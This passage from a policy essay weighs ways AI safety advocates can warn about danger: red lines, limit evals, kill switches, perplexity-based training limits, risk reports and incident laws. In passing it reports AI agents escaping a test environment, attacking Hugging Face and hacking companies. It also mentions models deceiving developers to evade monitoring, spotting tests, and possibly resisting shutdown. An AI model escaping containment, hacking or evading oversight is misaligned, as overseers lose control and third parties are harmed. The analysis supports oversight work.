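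Painter thought developers were quite likely to feel pressure to cross their own lines because a competitor had done so. He hoped they would at least admit it, since governments might know what to do if several companies announced that they were crossing lines they wished everyone had to respect. A British official in the audience then asked what Painter would realistically want from the government at that point. Painter had no particular measure in mind and preferred that governments write their own rules, which might be stricter than anything companies had volunteered. His worry about company influence is reasonable, but it left the official without an answer, which an advocate with a ladder could have given.

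### Fixing the test beforehand

Even with a ladder, people can argue about whether a model has reached a rung. Karnofsky tried to limit such arguments by pairing each tripwire with a limit eval, the hardest test of the capability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For chemical or biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through an entire harmless task as difficult as making one. A model that passed might still be of little use to a real attacker. But no harder practical test would be left, so Karnofsky thinks people should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability and take burdensome precautions.

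This settles what a pass means before anyone has a result to defend. The companies' thresholds at the time were much more open to dispute. Google's referred to "significantly enabling" a non-expert and OpenAI's to "meaningfully improved assistance", and two honest testers could easily disagree about whether a model had met either. A limit eval also makes cheaper tests useful. If one shows that a model clearly lacks a skill it needs to pass the limit eval, testers can stop there. On a ladder, the cheaper tests could mark the lower rungs and the limit eval the top one.

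Researchers can start designing a limit eval before any model could pass it. Karnofsky's earlier Carnegie Endowment paper describes experiments in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises amateurs by chat, while a control group gets no expert help. The results show which steps are hardest and where advice helps most. If amateurs still fail with the expert's help, a model that is only as good as the expert is probably less dangerous than people assumed.

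If the Beijing scientists had published a limit eval with their line on self-replication, such as an unaided escape from realistic security, everyone could have seen that the Fudan models had not passed it. Advocates would have lost a striking headline but kept a clear line. Limit evals help high lines more than low ones because they make a crossing harder to dispute but don't give anyone a new reason to respond to an early crossing.

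A numerical pass mark is not enough on its own either. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded most of Anthropic's pass marks for AI research ability, and the company still relied on a survey. This was defensible, because a pass was never meant to prove that the model had the ability. But advocates who want a test to be decisive need the developer to promise in advance what it will do if a model passes, and preferably to let someone else judge the result.

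Tests also go out of date. METR designed the RE-Bench research tasks to take experts eight hours, and Painter reported in 2025 that models already did roughly as well as the experts had in their first two hours. He expected it to become harder to show that models lack dangerous abilities. For AI research, he suggested looking at how much companies use AI internally, or at incident reports. These are harder to specify in advance than a test, and outsiders depend on the company to supply them.

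### Being able to stop

As an alternative to drawing unenforced lines, Manheim endorsed other people's proposal that governments first become able to monitor AI systems and shut them down if they later decide they must. Under this proposal, governments don't have to agree now on what would justify a shutdown.

Advocates would lose no credibility while they wait under this proposal, because AI systems can't quietly cross a line that nobody has drawn. It would also speed up the response if a line they draw later is crossed. And it could help in cases nobody had drawn a line for, such as the attack on Hugging Face, when an official with the power to halt OpenAI's research model could have done so.

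In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would create part of this ability. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce Department, order a developer to slow down a model that posed a catastrophic risk, or to shut it down if nothing less would work. Lieu argues that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure" and that the government currently has no option between doing nothing and a shutdown that would affect people around the world.

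The switch might not work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a powerful AI system runs on many computers at once, so there is no single plug to pull. Companies are experimenting with layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off their computing resources. Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A switch also can't reach models that people have already downloaded or that run in another country.

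*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an international treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until adequate protections exist. It includes a plan to build up to the full agreement in stages, since no one expects governments to sign it immediately. A national power to monitor and stop AI systems would be a sensible early stage, because a government that can't halt its own companies has little to offer in a treaty.

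If advocates can run only one campaign, they should probably seek the power to stop before they name any line, because that power could be useful in an emergency even without one. Naming a line first would leave them with Manheim's original problem. But lawmakers will ask when the power would be used, and inspectors need to know what to look for. A law that refers only to "catastrophic risk" leaves the decision to an official who may face the same doubtful evidence that troubled Anthropic. An administration that dislikes regulation could also have the power for years without using it.

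Advocates could try to get their red lines written into law. When a model reached one, the law would require an official to decide within a fixed time whether to order a slowdown, and to publish the reasons. The official might still decide against a slowdown, but advocates would then have a decision to challenge, which they don't have when AI systems cross a line set only in an open letter.

### Limits that are meant to move

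In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that companies would deliberately raise over time. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by its chief scientist, Pachocki, argues for a common measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next, the loss is the average of −ln *p* over the passage, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

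Developers measure log-perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current way of monitoring models, which relies on reading their written reasoning.

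Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned this into a broader proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI may surpass people, and companies could loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They tied the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do but gave no number for it, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They also didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

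They did report that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". So at least one leading company has paused on its own, though apparently not for long, since it released a new model in November. The pause also followed an incident, and stopping only because a metric had fallen to 0.7 would require more discipline.

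#### Whether the measure works

Perplexity has a clear advantage over a threshold for computing power because it directly reflects improvements in training methods. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considered it a better basis for pacing than computing power alone.

Comparing companies needs care, as Manheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), published the same day as Pachocki's post. Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.625. A limit of 0.7 would then require the second company to stop but not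 the first. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they are right, since one could, for example, divide the total loss by the number of words. Manheim complained that people who want a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave it to others to explain why it needs adjusting.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5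 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks developers could make the loss look worse while barely reducing the model's real ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to real text containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might find it hard to tell whether an unusual training objective was chosen to make the loss look worse.

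The objection most relevant to safety is that a limit on pretraining gives companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that reinforcement learning could turn a current pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could most likely build more capable successors despite the limit.

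Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity leaves out advances after pretraining, and he proposed it alongside other measurements, so he and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would make the limit harder to avoid, but they would also bring back the kind of tests that Anthropic found inconclusive.

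Even with an accurate measure, companies could discover better training methods and save them for later. If they kept up their present pace in private and capability normally doubled every four months, capability could jump up to eightfold when the limit was lifted after a year. AI systems might then cross several later red lines within weeks, leaving no time to prepare for any of them. For this reason, Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on training methods. They still think a perplexity limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare and companies could amend the standard later.

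#### Whether a moving limit can be credible

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, treats the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He doesn't develop the point, but it resembles Manheim's joke about officials who keep lowering the sign at the reservoir. Those officials look foolish because they move the sign only when the water has fallen. If they had announced years earlier that they would lower it five feet once the town had a filter that made the deeper water safe, they would be following their own rule when they moved it.

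A moving limit can therefore avoid the credibility problem if companies publish the condition for each move before they reach the limit, and someone else decides whether they have met it. The limit could then even be low enough that companies would soon reach it, stop, and start again after meeting the condition, which would show the public that it had made a difference. Without a published condition, listeners can't tell a justified move from a retreat, and after two or three moves they would reasonably assume that companies were retreating. Altman and Brockman's proposal is closer to a limit without published conditions, although it was only a starting point.

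The condition for resuming may be harder to write than the limit. A commenter on Manheim's post argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or is likely to find out soon. Pachocki himself expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse and models to become better at noticing when they are being tested. A company could then wait for years with a costly model it can't use, or accept weak evidence that its monitoring works. Manheim would reverse the burden by stopping all training until developers have agreed on the rules. Few companies would accept that, but it would give them a reason to agree quickly.

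Altman and Brockman's other reason for raising the limit, that human abilities have grown, is easier to abuse. People who work with AI can do more each time the AI improves. If a company counts that as growth in human ability, it can use each better model to help justify raising the limit for the next one.

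## Warning without drawing a future line

Even a moving limit requires someone to name a point that AI has not yet reached. Advocates can also warn without guessing which capability will matter next. They can hold developers to the standards of a few years ago, state the odds of harm, press for regular reports on the risks, or publicise what has already gone wrong.

### Commitments people would have made in 2020

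A short blog post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, proposes that AI companies behave as though they had written if-then commitments several years ago. It imagines a text from 2020 under which developers would pause if an AI system:

- showed what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to share its developers' aims;
- broke out of containment in a toy example;
- showed some degree of agentic ability.

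According to the post, AI has now done or nearly done all of these. The post argues that companies should pause because nobody knows which safeguards would be right, and that the pause should last at least until AI safety researchers agree on some and developers have fully implemented them. Readers may dispute whether AI reached each trigger, but the post treats this as unimportant because developers should restrict a system when it looks "potentially dangerous, not definitely dangerous". A model in the zone of ambiguity meets that standard almost by definition.

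The proposal is meant to stop people from gradually getting used to things that would once have alarmed them, which Painter also feared when he talked about boiling a frog. It uses a standard from 2020, which can't shift as people adjust.

But nobody wrote this text in 2020, and anyone writing it now knows what AI has done since. Suppose people in 2020 would have named 20 alarming capabilities, and AI has since reached six of them. Someone choosing three triggers today can take all three from those six and announce that AI has crossed every line, even though it has crossed only six of the 20 that people would have drawn in 2020.

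The triggers are also loose enough to fit much older systems. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. That looks like misaligned behaviour, and the program was somewhat agentic, so on a broad reading AI had met two of the three triggers four years before the imaginary text. A real author in 2020 would presumably have written something narrower.

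Advocates can avoid the problem of hindsight by quoting existing documents. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met a research threshold. Its earlier policy would have required security against state-backed thieves at roughly that threshold. Critics can hold Anthropic to the earlier wording, or at least ask why the company changed it.

People in 2020 could also have been wrong. They had little experience of capable AI agents and might have expected any agent with internet access to do serious damage quickly. Companies have since sold such agents to ordinary customers without a catastrophe, and that should count as evidence. Dropping a trigger is reasonable if researchers found that it was a poor sign of danger. But if the only evidence is that nothing terrible has happened yet, that is a weak reason to dismiss a danger that grows with capability. The containment trigger remains relevant,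 since OpenAI's agents broke out of a real test environment in 2026.

An ordinary if-then commitment appeals to sceptics because they expect it to require little of them. A retroactive one would take effect immediately, so hardly anyone who doesn't already want a pause will accept it. The pause could also last indefinitely, because AI safety researchers would have to agree before it ended.

### Odds instead of dates

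The writer who searched for the safety movement's failed predictions also advised advocates to emphasise their uncertainty and, when proposing a strict rule, to explain that it guards against a possible catastrophe, not a certain one. The rule is then like fire insurance, which is reasonable to buy even if the house never burns down, so advocates can't fairly be accused of a false alarm if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

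For example, an advocate who wants government inspectors at AI companies might say there is a 5% chance that models released in the next two years could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that this risk is high enough to justify inspections. If no such model is released in that time, the advocate will have called that outcome 95% likely, so a listener who remembers the odds has little reason to lose trust, as the earlier calculation showed.

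The writer also suggested, less confidently, that advocates focus less on forecasting when dangerous AI will arrive and more on making plans that would work if it came soon. If AI capable of taking over could plausibly arrive by 2027, advocates can campaign for policies that would help if it did, while admitting that it may take much longer. A good plan for 2027 probably differs from a good plan for 2040 but hardly from one for 2028, so an exact date adds little to the plan and gives critics something to disprove.

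However, a warning without a date may sound impossible to prove wrong. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to give dates, and the writer left open whether this was to his credit or a cop-out. Giving a probability for a stated period is a reasonable compromise. One year without the event can't refute it, but after dozens of such statements people can check whether the events an advocate called 5% likely happened about 5% of the time. This works for incidents and new capabilities but not for extinction, because nobody will ever have a record to check.

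The main objection is political. One commenter thought that hedged language rarely produces urgent action and that only technical experts mind overconfidence. The commenter wanted advocates to keep the nuance in detailed documents and sound confident in short public messages, and was willing to be accused of crying wolf if humanity survived.

But this commenter put the chance of catastrophe at about 90%, so sounding confident was also honest. Candour and urgency conflict for advocates whose own estimate is 5% or 10%, because they would mislead people by claiming 90%. They can still sound urgent about the stakes, for instance by pointing out that nobody would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. That won't persuade everyone. Another participant suspected that some people who are unmoved by a 10% risk care less about the future, and no choice of words will change that quickly.

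Another complaint in the same discussion was that many people hear any statement as confident, however carefully the speaker hedges it. News coverage gives this some support. When METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, it limited the claim to well-specified tasks. METR's team was not unanimous, and Brinsa reports that a rate of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised the team. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted these qualifications and said that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year ago.

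Conditional forecasts are just as easy to shorten. The subtitle of Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) is "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". If there is no superintelligence by November 2027, a critic could present this as a failed prediction by leaving out the first three words. Advocates can make such misquotation harder by putting the odds in the headline, where a reporter would have to remove them deliberately.

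### Regular risk reports

Advocates can also press developers to publish an account of the dangers every few months, whether or not a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic has required this of itself since February 2026. It hoped that publicising the gaps between its own safeguards and what it recommends for the whole industry would raise awareness and lead to better policy.

Under the July version of its policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and any internal model that poses significantly more risk than those Anthropic has already described. The information can be at most 30 days old. Anthropic must describe what the models can do, how that could lead to a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains, and must explain why the benefits justify that risk. It must also say where its practice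 departed from the previous report. If it determines, before the next report is due, that an internal model is significantly more dangerous, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risks from sabotage by AI models, automated research and the production of known chemical or biological weapons as "very low", though it called two of them "not negligible". It rated the risk from new kinds of weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. The company concluded that the benefits of its work to society outweighed the harms. By August the rating for misaligned models had risen from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists on that month's edition.

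That change was a warning, but few people would recognise it as one. Without numbers, "low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in ten thousand. If Anthropic gave probabilities, readers could see how much the risk had risen and whether the company had judged it accurately.

The August edition also contained a more concrete warning. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against weapons requests. It had switched on its stricter safeguards only in May 2025, so an eleven-month gap was almost certainly open in February 2026, when Anthropic rated this danger "very low". A red line on capability could not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in the safeguards, not the model's capabilities.

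#### What outside review adds

METR's review of the February section on automated research shows what an outsider can contribute. METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the company's evidence. It also objected to Anthropic's reasoning that a model poses little risk of this kind if it cannot fully automate research. If AI ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, research could still speed up enormously.

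METR also found that Anthropic had counted one employee's missing survey answer as a no. METR expected the company to correct this, so it published one review of the original text and another that allowed for the correction. A reviewer can tell the public that a company reached the right conclusion for poor reasons, which advocates can't do by announcing that AI has crossed a line.

Reviews take time, however. METR began its review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, about ten weeks after the Risk Report came out. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about half in ten weeks. By the time METR published, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that its conclusion did not apply to that model.

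Anthropic also had the right to veto that review, though it removed nothing. It had the same right over a lighter assessment in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied entirely on the company's internal version of the document. METR had much better access in November, but Anthropic's redactions left readers relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in a phrase Brinsa quotes. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

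Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and is redacted so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a report meets both conditions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may request a review at any time but had not done so for the August edition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should request one next time.

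An outside body could instead write the whole assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot of this approach, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. It examined the risk that AI agents inside those companies could start operating without permission. An outside assessment prevents companies from assessing themselves, but a company can decline to take part.

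The main objection to risk reports is that they never tell anyone to stop. Ratings could rise from "very low" to "low" to "moderate" over two years, with each step too small to cause alarm. Reports published two to four times a year could also miss a sudden change by coming out just before it. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

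### Reports of things that have gone wrong

Two American state laws base warnings on events instead of forecasts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful AI models 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an authority. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report such incidents within 72 hours.

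California's definition mostly covers harm that has already happened, which is the obvious objection to these laws. It includes deaths or injuries that result from a loss of control or from someone stealing or tampering with a model, as well as harm from a catastrophe. But it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody has to be hurt for this to be reported, so the report could give some lead time.

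The attack on Hugging Face would have been a difficult case. It apparently injured nobody, so the duty to report would have depended on whether OpenAI's agents had deceived the company and whether the attack revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. A more secretive developer could have kept quiet and called it an ordinary security failure, which is roughly how OpenAI first saw it. People can argue about whether an incident meets a legal definition just as they argue about whether AI has crossed a red line.

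A reporting deadline would still help. The public waited at least 15 weeks to learn that Google's Gemini models had hacked three companies. If a law had clearly covered such attacks, officials could have learned of them within days of Google's discovery.

The public might not have learned any sooner, though. California keeps individual incident reports confidential, and its first anonymised annual summary is not due until 2027. Advocates who want these laws to warn the public would have to ask the state to publish reports promptly and name the company. They would also need a way to rank incidents by severity, because tens of thousands were under investigation in September.

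Both laws are also fairly lenient. The RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. A company might prefer paying the fine to facing a scandal. California's law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models below that level will become more dangerous as training methods improve.

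Incident reporting works best if small failures come before large ones. That order seems likely for theft, hacking and poorly supervised agents. Incident reporting would fail completely if the first serious failure killed everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect with superintelligence.

### The alternatives beside a red line

| Way of warning | Lead time | Clarity to the public | What advocates lose if nothing happens |
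|---|---|---|---|
| Red line | Long if the line is low, short if it is high | Simple to state, but people often dispute the crossing | Trust, especially if listeners took the line for a forecast |
| Retroactive commitment | None to wait for, since the pause is already due | Easy to understand, and easy to dismiss as hindsight | Little through failed forecasts, more if everyone ignores the demand |
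| Stated odds | As long as the advocate chooses | Poor, because reporters and critics drop the odds | Very little if the odds were low |
| Regular risk reports | Depends on the gap between reports and the time for review | Poor, because they are long and technical | Almost nothing |
| Incident reporting | Depends on small failures coming first | Good once an incident is public, but California keeps reports confidential | Nothing, because the event has already happened |

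The acceleration of AI research in 2026 helps compare these approaches. A retroactive commitment would have required a halt years earlier, for other reasons. An advocate who had said in August that there was a one in three chance that Anthropic had already doubled its pace of research would look sensible now, though few people would have noticed. The incident laws would have produced no report, because faster research does not injure anyone.

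The Risk Report and METR's reviews gave outsiders the most information. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Four days later, the company said it had met the threshold.

Anthropic, METR and Cotra could argue about the same question because Anthropic had published a threshold. If Anthropic's policy had not specified a factor of 2, METR's figure of 1.97 would have been just another estimate of how fast AI was improving, and nobody could have asked Anthropic whether it had crossed a line. Regular risk reports therefore seem to work better alongside a line than in place of one.
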